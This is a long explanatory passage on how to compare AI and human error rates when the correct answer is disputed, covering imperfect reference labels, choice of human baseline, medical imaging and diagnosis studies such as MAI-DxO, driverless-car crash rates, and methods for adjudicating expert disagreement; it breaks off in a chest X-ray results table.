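# How to decide whether an AI makes fewer errors than people when the right answer is disputed

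## What an error-rate comparison needs, and three ways the truth fails

An error-rate comparison tests whether an AI system reaches the wrong answer less often than the people who now do the same job. Hospitals run such tests before they let software read X-rays, developers and regulators run them for driverless cars, and armed forces face the same question when software proposes targets. In the simplest test, the AI and the people judge the same set of cases with known answers, and the testers count the mistakes. But for many of the judgments that an organisation might hand over, nobody has a list of correct answers, only another judgment made by people who also make mistakes.

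### The basic terms

In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The *ground truth* is the correct answer or real outcome against which we would ideally judge that decision, here whether the woman has cancer. A *label* is the answer recorded in a dataset to stand in for the ground truth, such as "normal" in her file. The *reference standard* is the procedure that produces the labels, such as a biopsy (examining a tissue sample) or a vote among three radiologists.

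The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists "ground truth" as a synonym for reference standard in its digital health glossary. But *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), a guideline for research papers, tells researchers to stop using "ground truth" because it implies a certainty that medical labels often lack. The objection is fair, but it is also a reason to keep separate terms for the label and the patient's actual condition, since without a term for the condition we can't say that the label is wrong.

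The *human baseline* is the measured error rate of the people whose judgment the AI would replace or assist, such as the share of cancers that a clinic's own radiologists miss. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing general-purpose AI, calls for people to do the same tasks as the machine with the same instructions and tools. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a question about general ability but would be useless for judging an AI that reads mammograms. Headlines about AI and humans contradict each other partly because the tasks and the people sampled differ, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026).

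A *miss* is a real case that the judge did not flag, such as a tumour that a radiologist passes as normal. A *false alarm* is a flag on something that is not a real case, such as a scan that leads to a biopsy for a healthy woman. Medical papers usually report how often a test is right instead. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of how researchers assess medical tests, treats these two as the basic measures of accuracy. A single accuracy figure counts misses and false alarms equally, though they are rarely equally harmful.

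*Prevalence* is the share of cases that are real, say one woman in a hundred with cancer. It strongly affects what share of flags are correct. Suppose a reader is right 90% of the time, both for women with cancer and for women without it. Among 1,000 women, the reader flags 9 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who do not, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) derived the same figure in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. A program that never flagged anyone would be right for 99% of these women.

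A *confidence interval* is the range of values that remain plausible given the data, allowing for chance in which cases were sampled. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of software that looks for inflammation at the root tips of teeth, cites a sensitivity of 61.0% for digital dental X-rays, with a 95% interval from 38.3% to 79.8%. Even with eight studies combined, the X-rays might catch well under half of the disease or nearly four-fifths of it. An interval of this kind accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by wrong labels.

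### A perfect judge that scores 90%

Suppose a panel of experts labels 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 of them wrong without anyone knowing. An AI that gets every case right disagrees with the panel on those 100, so it scores 90%.

Now suppose a doctor shares 50 of the panel's mistakes and makes 10 others. The doctor is right on the other 50 cases that the panel got wrong, but is marked wrong on them. Those 50 cases and the doctor's 10 other mistakes make 60 disagreements with the panel, so the doctor scores 94%. The doctor's real errors also number 60 (the 50 shared ones and the 10 others), so the doctor's true accuracy is 94% too. The doctor is the more accurate judge but scores four points lower.

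| Judge | Panel mistakes shared | Other mistakes | Score against the panel | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Doctor | 50 | 10 | 94% | 94% |
| Exact copy of the panel | 100 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

The bottom row matters because developers often train an AI on labels from the same kind of panel that later grades it. An AI that learned the panel's habits perfectly would get full marks even though it was the least accurate of the three.

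The arithmetic generalises. If the panel makes P mistakes and a judge shares S of them, then on yes-or-no cases:

scored errors = true errors + P − 2S

A judge who shares exactly half of the panel's mistakes gets an accurate score, as the doctor happens to here. Sharing fewer lowers the score, and sharing more raises it. Both scores shift by the same amount when the AI and the doctor share the same number of mistakes with the panel, so the gap between them is wrong only when S differs. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same pattern more generally, with measured accuracy commonly too low when the errors of the classifier and the reference are unrelated, and too high when they strongly coincide. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, also warned that an imperfect reference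 can bias the comparison between two tests as well as the figure for each.

Statistical analysis would not reveal this error. With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval is about 92.5% to 95.5% for the doctor and about 88% to 92% for the AI. Because the intervals do not overlap, an analyst would report the wrong ranking as a secure result. Adding 10,000 cases from the same panel would narrow the intervals and make the wrong ranking look more secure.

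Correct answers do sometimes get marked wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-mark six sets of physics problems on which leading AI models had done poorly. One automatic grader had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same number. On a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, the physicists corrected 29 questions or answers and dropped one. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same marking program. But on four of the six sets, the physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They would have missed a wrong answer that matched a wrong key, so the corrected scores on those four sets may be somewhat too high.

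The opposite error occurs in studies of dental X-rays, where an AI can get credit for repeating a human mistake. Of the 44 studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, 33 took their labels from a person's reading of the same image the AI saw, and one gave no usable description of its labels. If a lesion does not show up on the image, both the reader and the AI miss it, and the study counts the AI's answer of "healthy" as correct. Research on human cadavers found that a single digital X-ray had a sensitivity of 27% when checked against tissue samples. The reviewers calculated that if a model simply reproduced what human readers see, a reported sensitivity of 90% would correspond to a sensitivity of about 26% for the disease itself. They present this as a scenario rather than a correction, because a real model may also detect signs that readers miss.

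One commercial product had a reported sensitivity of 92.3% when the labels came from two people reading the same X-rays. In another study, specialists took the labels from three-dimensional scans, and the product's sensitivity was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

### Disputed, rare and politically shaped labels

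The cases so far have a right answer that the panel got wrong. Labels also fail for other reasons, and the fix depends on the reason.

Sometimes experts dispute the answer. One radiologist thinks a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour, another thinks it is a scar, and no further test settles the matter. The right answer can also be unsettled for a whole disease. Surgery has long been the reference standard for diagnosing endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, but *The problem with the ‘truth’* notes that surgery has known limits and that it is unclear what the gold standard now is.

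The choice of reference can then decide the result. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI's advice, and scored the same answers against two sets of labels. Against the labels of a public image collection, the advice raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, more than chance would readily explain. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then put 23 of the 50 images in the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, which chance could explain. However, having fewer images makes any effect harder to detect, and the panel's members agreed poorly before they conferred, so their labels can't be treated as the truth either.

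People's labels also change with the conditions they work under. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, analysed the work of five readers who marked cell nuclei once without software suggestions and once with them. Average agreement with a separate, unchanging AI stayed near 55% both times, but in about a fifth of the paired judgments the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it.

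Dispute can also hide a real difference in skill, because when two doctors split on a case, a coin toss will always agree with one of them. Elangovan and colleagues compared radiologists with AI models on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.66, but the model trailed by 0.35 on the images where the labellers were unanimous.

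A rule for combining votes can even make a model score higher than people. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes a collection of online comments whose makers kept an emotion tag if at least two people had chosen it. One comment kept only the tag "approval", which three of its five readers had not chosen. A language model matched such consensus tags better than 87% of the human taggers did. Kucharski thinks the model had at best learned the rule for combining votes, which seems right.

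Hardly anyone disputes whether a road death happened, but road deaths are rare, so it is hard to observe enough of them. If human drivers had one fatal crash per hundred million miles, an equally dangerous driverless fleet would still have about a 90% chance of covering its first ten million miles without one, so a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence of safety.

In other cases an interested party controls the record. When an air strike kills civilians, the armed force that carried it out often also decides whether to investigate and what to publish. Witnesses may know what happened, but their knowledge may never reach the dataset. Undercounting distorts a comparison when it affects human and AI decisions unequally. Suppose strikes chosen with an AI kill twice as many civilians as strikes chosen without one, but the force confirms those deaths a third as often. The AI then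 appears to do a third less harm. Records can also be biased without any intent to mislead. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, notes that a model may appear accurate because it reproduces a historical bias in diagnosis.

Each problem needs a different remedy. For a disputed scan, it can help to consult more experts or use a kind of evidence that the AI did not see, and an analyst can report results separately for cases on which the experts agree. None of that helps with road deaths, which require more miles of driving or a more frequent event that reliably accompanies fatal crashes. If the record-keeper has a stake in the result, more data from them makes matters worse by narrowing the interval around a slanted figure, so someone with independent access should make a second count. Many real comparisons need several of these remedies. Breast cancer, for example, is uncommon among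 women who attend screening, and radiologists also disagree about what they see.

### Medicine, driving and war

Medicine has the most controlled evidence, because researchers can assign patients at random to care with or without AI, and the correct answer sometimes becomes known later. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, used these cancers to compare AI-supported screening with usual practice in a trial called MASAI. According to Lund University, the AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on risk and marked suspicious areas, while in ordinary screening two radiologists read every image. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the work rather than a machine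 with a doctor.

No panel marks the continuous stream of small decisions a driverless car makes, so analysts count crashes and divide by distance. They compare the result with a benchmark rate for human drivers, such as crashes per million miles on similar roads. The two counts rarely come from the same source. Much of the human figure comes from police reports, which leave out many minor collisions, while the companies that run driverless fleets log their own vehicles in great detail. Those companies also have a commercial stake in the result.

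In military targeting, software sifts surveillance data and proposes people or buildings to attack. It has to be compared with the analysts and commanders who would otherwise choose the targets, but armed forces seldom publish error rates for them. Mistaking a civilian for a fighter is a false alarm, and overlooking a fighter is a miss. The nearest thing to a reference standard is a civilian harm assessment, an official or independent finding of how many civilians, if any, an attack killed or injured. Investigators may not be able to reach the site, and the parties may disagree about who was a civilian.

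### The steps of the comparison

Someone who wants to run such a comparison, or to check one that a vendor has supplied, can take the work in this order:

1. Define the decision that the AI would take over, and choose the people whose errors it has to beat, under the conditions in which they really work.
2. Decide how to produce the reference answers, and measure how far the experts behind them disagree.
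3. If no reference is trustworthy, work out what range of accuracies the data still allow.
4. Check whether outcomes are visible only where a human made a particular decision, as when only the patients whom a doctor sends for a biopsy get a firm diagnosis.
5. Where possible, test what happens to people and not only whether answers match labels.
6. For harms that come with exposure, put the human and AI counts on the same footing: the same kinds of road, the same definition of a crash, and an allowance for unreported events.
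7. Calculate how much experience the rarest serious harm requires before a clean record means anything.
8. Find out who keeps the record, what they stand to gain, and whether an independent count exists.
9. Set the bar before the results come in, including how many extra false alarms one avoided miss is worth.
10. Hand over the work in stages and keep measuring, because the cases, the people and the software will all change.

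## Choosing the task and the human to compare against

### What the AI would take over

A hospital that buys software to read chest X-rays can use it in several ways. The software could issue reports without a radiologist. It could write a draft for a radiologist to correct, or read each scan after the radiologist and raise an alert when the two disagree. It could also sort the queue, so that radiologists see only the suspicious scans. The same software leads to different errors in each role. If it works alone, every miss reaches a patient. If a radiologist corrects its drafts, patients suffer from the misses the radiologist also overlooks, and from any correct findings the radiologist deletes.

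A test of the AI alone therefore doesn't predict how the AI and a radiologist will perform together. Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and the radiologist gets 800 right. Both are right on 750 cases and both are wrong on 50. On the other 200 they disagree, and the AI is right on 150 of those. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer and has the last word, the result depends on what happens in the disagreements:

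| What the radiologist does in a disagreement | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the original answer | 800 |
| Picks at random | 850 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 900 |
| Always picks the right answer | 950 |

A radiologist who accepted 120 of the AI's 150 good corrections, but gave up 25 of the 50 answers that only the radiologist had right, would finish with 895 correct answers. The hospital would be paying for a check that made the results slightly worse than the AI's alone. The two solo scores don't measure how much the mistakes overlap, or how well the radiologist chooses between the answers. The radiologist may also read less carefully once the AI's answer is on the screen, and then the radiologist's solo score of 800 no longer holds.

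A person and an AI working together can also do better than either does alone. In *LungDiag*, a study of software that diagnoses lung diseases from electronic health records, nine respiratory physicians and the software worked on the same 110 records. The software's first-choice diagnoses had an F1 score of 0.745, compared with 0.541 for the best physician. With the software's help, the physicians reached 0.834. A manager who had seen only the separate scores might have replaced the physicians and got less accurate diagnoses.

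To find out which of these will happen, researchers have to test the AI alone, the people alone and the two together on the same cases. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has this kind of design. Forty-two orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases on their own. Later the same day, without looking anything up in between, they went through the cases again with an AI's suggestions of one main diagnosis and five alternatives. Any improvement could come partly from seeing the cases a second time, not just from the AI's advice. A control group that reconsidered the cases without the AI would separate the two effects.

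An organisation that plans to keep people involved needs to test how they perform with the AI. Good results from a trial in which doctors made the final decisions can't be relied on if the organisation plans to remove people.

### The average driver, the careful driver and the one who would have driven

Driverless cars show why the choice of human matters. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) estimated that Waymo's driverless taxis had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. But an average for all human drivers includes people who were drunk, texting or half asleep.

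As an invented example, suppose drunk and distracted drivers cover 5% of the miles and account for 40% of crash involvements, which count every driver in a crash regardless of fault. Everyone else then has 60% of the involvements on 95% of the miles, so their rate per mile is about 63% of the average. A fleet 20% safer than the average driver would crash about 27% more often per mile than these other drivers, while a fleet 68% safer than average would crash about half as often as they do. The second fleet would only match them if drunk and distracted drivers accounted for about 70% of all involvements on the same 5% of the miles.

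The real shares are hard to establish. Police may record that a driver in a crash had been drinking, but nobody logs how many miles people drive sober. Analysts also have to sort by driver rather than by crash, because a drunk driver can hit a careful driver or a driverless car. If an analyst deleted every crash that involved a drunk driver from the human record but left such crashes in the fleet's record, careful humans would look safer than they are.

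The average is a sensible comparison for a city that wants to predict its total number of crashes, as long as the people who switch to driverless cars are typical drivers. It is also the figure for which data exist. But a sober driver who switched to the fleet with the 20% advantage would be in more danger than before. Nobody accepts drunk driving from a professional driver, so it seems odd to give a machine credit for driving better than a drunk person. British law accordingly measures driverless cars against a careful and competent driver. That standard would delay the introduction of the 20% fleet even where the fleet would prevent crashes overall.

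Beating the best practitioner is a reasonable test of the claim that a machine exceeds all human skill, as when IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess. It is rarely the right test for a hospital to use, because the best radiologist can't read every scan.

The organisation's own alternative to the AI is often none of these. At three in the morning it may be a tired junior doctor, and in a village clinic it may be a two-week wait for any reading. Some passengers in a driverless taxi would otherwise have taken a bus. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects to the comparison with human drivers for this reason, and cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. If we assume that driverless taxis cut deaths by the same 68% as crashes, their passengers would still die at about three times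 the rate of transit riders.

The best comparison for a deployment decision is with whoever would otherwise do the work, because the AI would remove that person's errors. A careful practitioner is a better minimum standard where the risk falls on people who had no say, such as pedestrians. The current worker might also improve. If a second reader or an alcohol ignition lock would prevent as many errors for less money, the AI should have to beat that too.

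### Equal conditions and working conditions

A fair test of ability gives the AI and the people the same information, time and tools, and a similar reason to try hard. This is easy to get wrong. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, seven AI models listed an average of 4.4 to 5.6 possible diagnoses per question, while experienced gastroenterologists listed 1.4. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right disease appears anywhere in the list, the models get three or four guesses for each one from a doctor. Doctors filling in a survey also have less reason to list every possibility than doctors with a sick patient. The researchers also asked the models for the single most likely diagnosis, and a comparison on that answer alone is fairer.

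A hospital considering replacing doctors with an AI, however, needs a test that gives each side what it would have on the job. The doctor can examine the patient and phone a colleague, while the AI may see only the notes. Such a test can give quite different results from one under equal conditions, as happened in a well-known study of medical diagnosis.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published in *Science* a comparison between general physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO. The system works through a case in steps, choosing questions and tests based on earlier answers and results (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). Most medical AI models receive all the information at once.

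Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) set out the design in an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They took 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects cases for their difficulty and teaching value. A doctor or an AI began with two or three sentences about the patient, and could then ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis.

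A separate language model held the full case file and revealed only what the player requested. When a player ordered a test that was not in the file, this model generated a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the player was on the wrong track. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the player's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A diagnosis that scored 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that it would have led to much the same treatment as the published diagnosis.

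MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. In the 2025 version the underlying model was usually o3, which also did the marking, so the marking might have favoured the AI. In-house physicians checked this by re-marking 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from human doctors. They disagreed with o3's marking on five, and thought it was too strict in four of those. So few errors could not explain the gap in the results.

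The 2025 comparison used 21 general physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed their questions into the same chat interface and had no time limit, but they could not use search engines, AI models or any other online medical source. Each completed an average of 36 of the 56 most recent cases, and their average score was 19.9%. MAI-DxO scored 79.9% on a low-cost setting and 85.5% on its most accurate one. The AI's scores covered all 304 cases, but this difference probably didn't favour the AI, since AI systems tended to do better on the 56 cases that the doctors saw.

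The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%, but part of that doctor's lead over the others was probably luck. If all 21 had been equally skilled, with a 20% chance of solving each of 36 cases, the top score would still have averaged about 33%. The top score in a small group therefore tends to overstate the skill of the person who got it.

Nori and colleagues banned outside sources because the journal's cases are online, and because they wanted to measure what the doctors themselves knew. That is reasonable for a test of ability, but few doctors work under such a ban. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the *Science* results, physicians scored 22% on the complex cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Allowing references reduced the AI's lead from nearly four times the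 doctors' accuracy to a little over twice.

The comparator is a bigger problem. A general physician who met one of these patients would often refer them to a specialist, and neither version of the study tested specialist teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether such an AI should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. A lone generalist is the right comparator for a remote clinic that has no specialist to call, but the 36% is weak evidence of the error rate that MAI-DxO would have to beat at a large teaching hospital.

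The *Science* study also included more typical cases from an emergency department. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and physicians scored 47%, a gap of 33 percentage points, compared with 47 points on the journal's cases. The smaller gap is still large, and it is more relevant to most hospitals.

Simulated cases omit much of clinical practice. None of the patients in the 304 journal cases was healthy or had only a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A doctor or AI that suspected a rare disease in everyone would do well on those cases but raise many false alarms in a clinic. The simulation included the price of tests but not their risks, their discomfort or the time patients wait for results. It also didn't include treatment, so the scores can't show whether anyone would have been better off. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center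 in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently.

Using real patient records makes the test less artificial. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess gave an OpenAI model actual emergency cases at three points between arrival and admission. In early cases the model found the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. But the emergency comparison used only two physicians, both experienced. Testing them on more cases would give a better estimate of their accuracy, but finding out whether they are typical would require more physicians. Epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Large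 language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), recommends treating such models as aids until researchers have tested them on new patients.

### What a sound human baseline needs

Researchers who study language models ran into these problems earlier. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined claims that AI had overtaken people at understanding text in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* On SuperGLUE, a popular set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. The systems answered every test question, but on most tasks people answered a sample of only 100, in one case 3% of the test. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone can move a score by about six points in either direction.

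The testers also calculated the human scores in different ways. For most tasks they took a majority vote among several workers, but for one they averaged individual scores. This choice can change the baseline considerably. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the AI has to beat 80% when compared with their average and 94% when compared with their majority vote. On six of the tasks, the testers also admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round, so the baseline did not represent the average worker.

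Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks the researchers did not disclose it. Declerck and colleagues suspected that low pay had lowered some of the human scores. They also complained that papers often left out who the workers were and what training they had received. Pay and training matter for professionals too. A doctor who has never used the test's chat window needs some practice first, and one working through cases unpaid after a shift may not perform as they normally would.

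Later work turned some of these complaints into reporting rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer that uses a human baseline should report how many people took part, how it recruited them, their results, the test conditions, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and justify the reference point it uses instead.

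*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests in which AI models interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, just one gave the screen resolution and just one stated a time limit, so readers of the others can't tell whether people studied each image or glanced at it.

Anyone who commissions a baseline should also ask for each person's answer to each case, with names removed. An average can't show whether one poor reader lowered it, how many of the reference panel's mistakes the people shared, or how often they were right where the AI was wrong. Shared mistakes can reverse a ranking, and how often people are right where the AI is wrong limits what a human check can add.

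## Building a reference answer when experts disagree

Once an organisation has chosen the people its AI has to beat, it needs reference answers for marking the AI and those people. The options range from asking one expert per case to waiting years to see what happens to the patient. Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is a good example because researchers at Google graded the same photographs in more than one way.

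### From one expert to a later outcome

One expert is the cheapest reference but can overlook a lot. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to most severe. The specialists worked alone first, then discussed every image they had graded differently until they agreed. Measured against the agreed grades, each specialist alone had caught only 74% to 82% of the images with moderate or worse disease, though each had wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. If the specialist who caught 74.4% had supplied the labels, a perfect AI would have been marked down for about 54 false alarms on images that did show moderate or worse disease.

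A majority vote requires at least three readings per case and removes mistakes that only one reader makes. The three specialists' majority caught 88.1% of the diseased images. It missed 25, and graded 22 of those as completely healthy. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the readers share, and it discards the view of a lone reader who noticed something the others didn't.

Adjudication means settling a disputed label by discussion, as the retina specialists did, or by asking a further expert. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a test of AI on the records of patients with a bone marrow cancer, when two annotators disagreed, a senior haematologist saw both answers side by side and settled the question. Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, and a confident panel member can persuade the others. Both studies also accepted answers without further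 review when the first readers agreed.

A different adjudicator might also reach a different answer. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical experts whether passages of chatbot health advice contained a factual error. Earlier checkers had disagreed on most of these passages. Two experts judged 114 of the passages independently and agreed on 81%. But the experts answered "error" about 89% of the time, and two people answering "error" at random at that rate would agree on about 80%.

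A composite reference combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* evaluated four laboratory tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea by running all four on each sample. To assess one test, the researchers counted a sample as infected if at least two of the other three were positive. Leaving out the test under study keeps its result from influencing the reference it is scored against. The method requires several tests per sample, and tests that work in the same way can make the same errors. All four detect the bacteria's genetic material, so all four might react to remnants of an infection that treatment has already cured.

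A composite is therefore more useful when it includes a different kind of evidence. Krause and colleagues judged swelling at the centre of the retina from fatty deposits visible in flat photographs. They recommended adding cross-sectional scans, which show the swelling itself.

A biopsy or several years of follow-up usually comes closest to the truth, because neither depends on anyone's reading of the original image. But a biopsy needle can miss a tumour, pathologists disagree about some tissue samples, and a cancer that appears two years after a scan may not have been there when the scan was taken. Doctors also take biopsies mainly from patients they already suspect of having cancer, and a biopsy can confirm a cancer that would never have harmed the patient (overdiagnosis). Follow-up takes so long that the developer may have replaced the software before the results arrive.

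### How adjudication changed one model's score

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their AI against both the specialists' majority vote and the adjudicated grades. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Model | AUC against the majority vote | AUC against the adjudicated grades |
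|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The model with sharper images ranked 2.2% of the pairs wrongly by the first standard and 4.0% by the second, although neither the model nor the photographs had changed. The full model scored the same on both. Its lead was therefore 0.8 percentage points under the first standard and 2.6 under the second, so no fixed correction can convert one set of scores into the other. The researchers chose the full model's settings with the help of 3,737 other images that specialists had adjudicated in the same way. The model may have learned some of those specialists' conventions, which could account for part of its lead.

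The retina specialists' scores also need care, because each specialist had helped write the answers. Elangovan and colleagues faced an extreme form of this problem with about 200,000 German mammograms. Two doctors had read each image, and a further opinion settled disagreements. The researchers had no separate doctor to test, so they picked one of the original readings at random as the human answer. Where the two doctors had agreed, that reading was also the reference, so the human score had to be 1.00. The AI's accuracy of 0.58 on those images may be worrying, but the gap of 0.42 doesn't measure how much better the doctors were.

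### Carelessness and evidence that doesn't settle the case

Better labelling can remove only some disagreement. Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the adjudicated one. In 69 of these, the ophthalmologists had overlooked a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 39, the disagreement was over whether a mark was disease or an artefact such as dust on the lens. Looking again, or comparing the photograph with others from the same camera, can settle many such cases.

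Other disputes came from the wording of the scale. The specialists found that the boundary between moderate and severe disease was not always clear in the standard definitions, and many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise ones. A shared definition makes the labels consistent, but another panel could reasonably set the boundary elsewhere.

Sometimes experts disagree because the image doesn't contain enough information. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, call this *inherent uncertainty*, and use *annotation uncertainty* for doubt that comes from unreliable labelling. More annotators, better training or a better labelling tool can reduce annotation uncertainty, but neither they nor adjudication can reveal what a photograph of a rash doesn't show. To find that out, a doctor in a clinic would ask the patient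 questions or order a test.

Stutz and colleagues therefore keep a distribution of possible answers for each case. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two dermatologists say a rash is eczema and one says psoriasis. A majority vote records "eczema" and discards the split. The statistical approach estimates how likely each possible division of opinion among all dermatologists is, given these three votes. If every division was equally likely beforehand, the chance that most dermatologists would say eczema is about 69%. An AI that answers "eczema" then gets 0.69 of a point instead of the full point it would get under a majority vote.

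Now suppose 30 dermatologists look at the rash and split 20 to 10. The chance that eczema is the leading opinion rises to about 96%, so the extra readings have removed most of the annotation uncertainty. But a third of the dermatologists still say psoriasis, and asking another thousand might not change that. The split also doesn't mean that the patient has a one-in-three chance of psoriasis, because the doctors could share a misconception.

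In the actual study, dermatologists gave ranked lists of possible conditions, which required a more elaborate model. Stutz and colleagues found that a large part of the dataset was substantially uncertain and that the usual scoring severely overestimated the AI's performance. Scores changed by several percentage points depending on how reliable the researchers assumed the dermatologists were, enough to affect which AI looked best. The method has no good way to measure that reliability, so an evaluator should report results for a range of assumed values. The method also assumes that the doctors' opinions are independent, which is doubtful for doctors who trained on the same textbooks.

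An evaluator without a statistician can at least ask reviewers why they disagree. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, reviewers first gave their own verdicts. Where a verdict differed from the reference, they saw the reference panel's reasoning and chose to revise their verdict, keep it, or call the case ambiguous because both readings were defensible. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a prostate cancer study, has a similar rule for software that extracts facts from medical records. Where the record is ambiguous, the researchers will report a ceiling on the accuracy any method could reach and won't count the case against the software.

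### Reporting results by how far the experts agreed

Elangovan and colleagues use a simple formula to show how far disputed cases hide differences in skill. Let *p* be the probability that an expert gives the answer that most of their peers would give. If the test treats the majority answer as correct and experts answer independently, then

expected accuracy of another expert = *p*

Tossing a coin on yes-or-no cases gives an expected score of 50%. The expert therefore beats the coin by 40 points when *p* is 0.9, but by only 10 points when *p* is 0.6. It takes about ten cases to tell 90% from 50%, and nearly 200 to tell 60% from 50%. When *p* is 0.6, an expert's chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 cases is about 1 in 60,000. Even an excellent diagnostician would struggle to score that high, because matching a 3–2 majority depends partly on which five people happened to be on the panel.

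The F1 score, which the study uses alongside accuracy, needs a second formula. F1 is twice the number of real cases caught, divided by that same number plus the misses and the false alarms. If a share *m* of the cases are real, then

expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

At the same level of skill, the expected F1 score is much lower when the disease is rare. With *p* at 0.9, it is 0.90 when half the cases have the disease, 0.64 when a tenth do, and 0.15 when one in a hundred does.

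The 500 chest X-rays came from Stanford. The reference answer was the majority view of the five radiologists who labelled them. Three other radiologists provided the human baseline, so none of them was graded against an answer they had helped set. The table compares the average of those three with Gemini 3 on two findings: an enlarged heart, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Split among the five | Images | Human F1 | Gemini 3 F1 | Human accuracy | Gemini 3 accuracy |
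|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| Enlarged heart | 4–1 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 79% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | All | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 81% | 75% |
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
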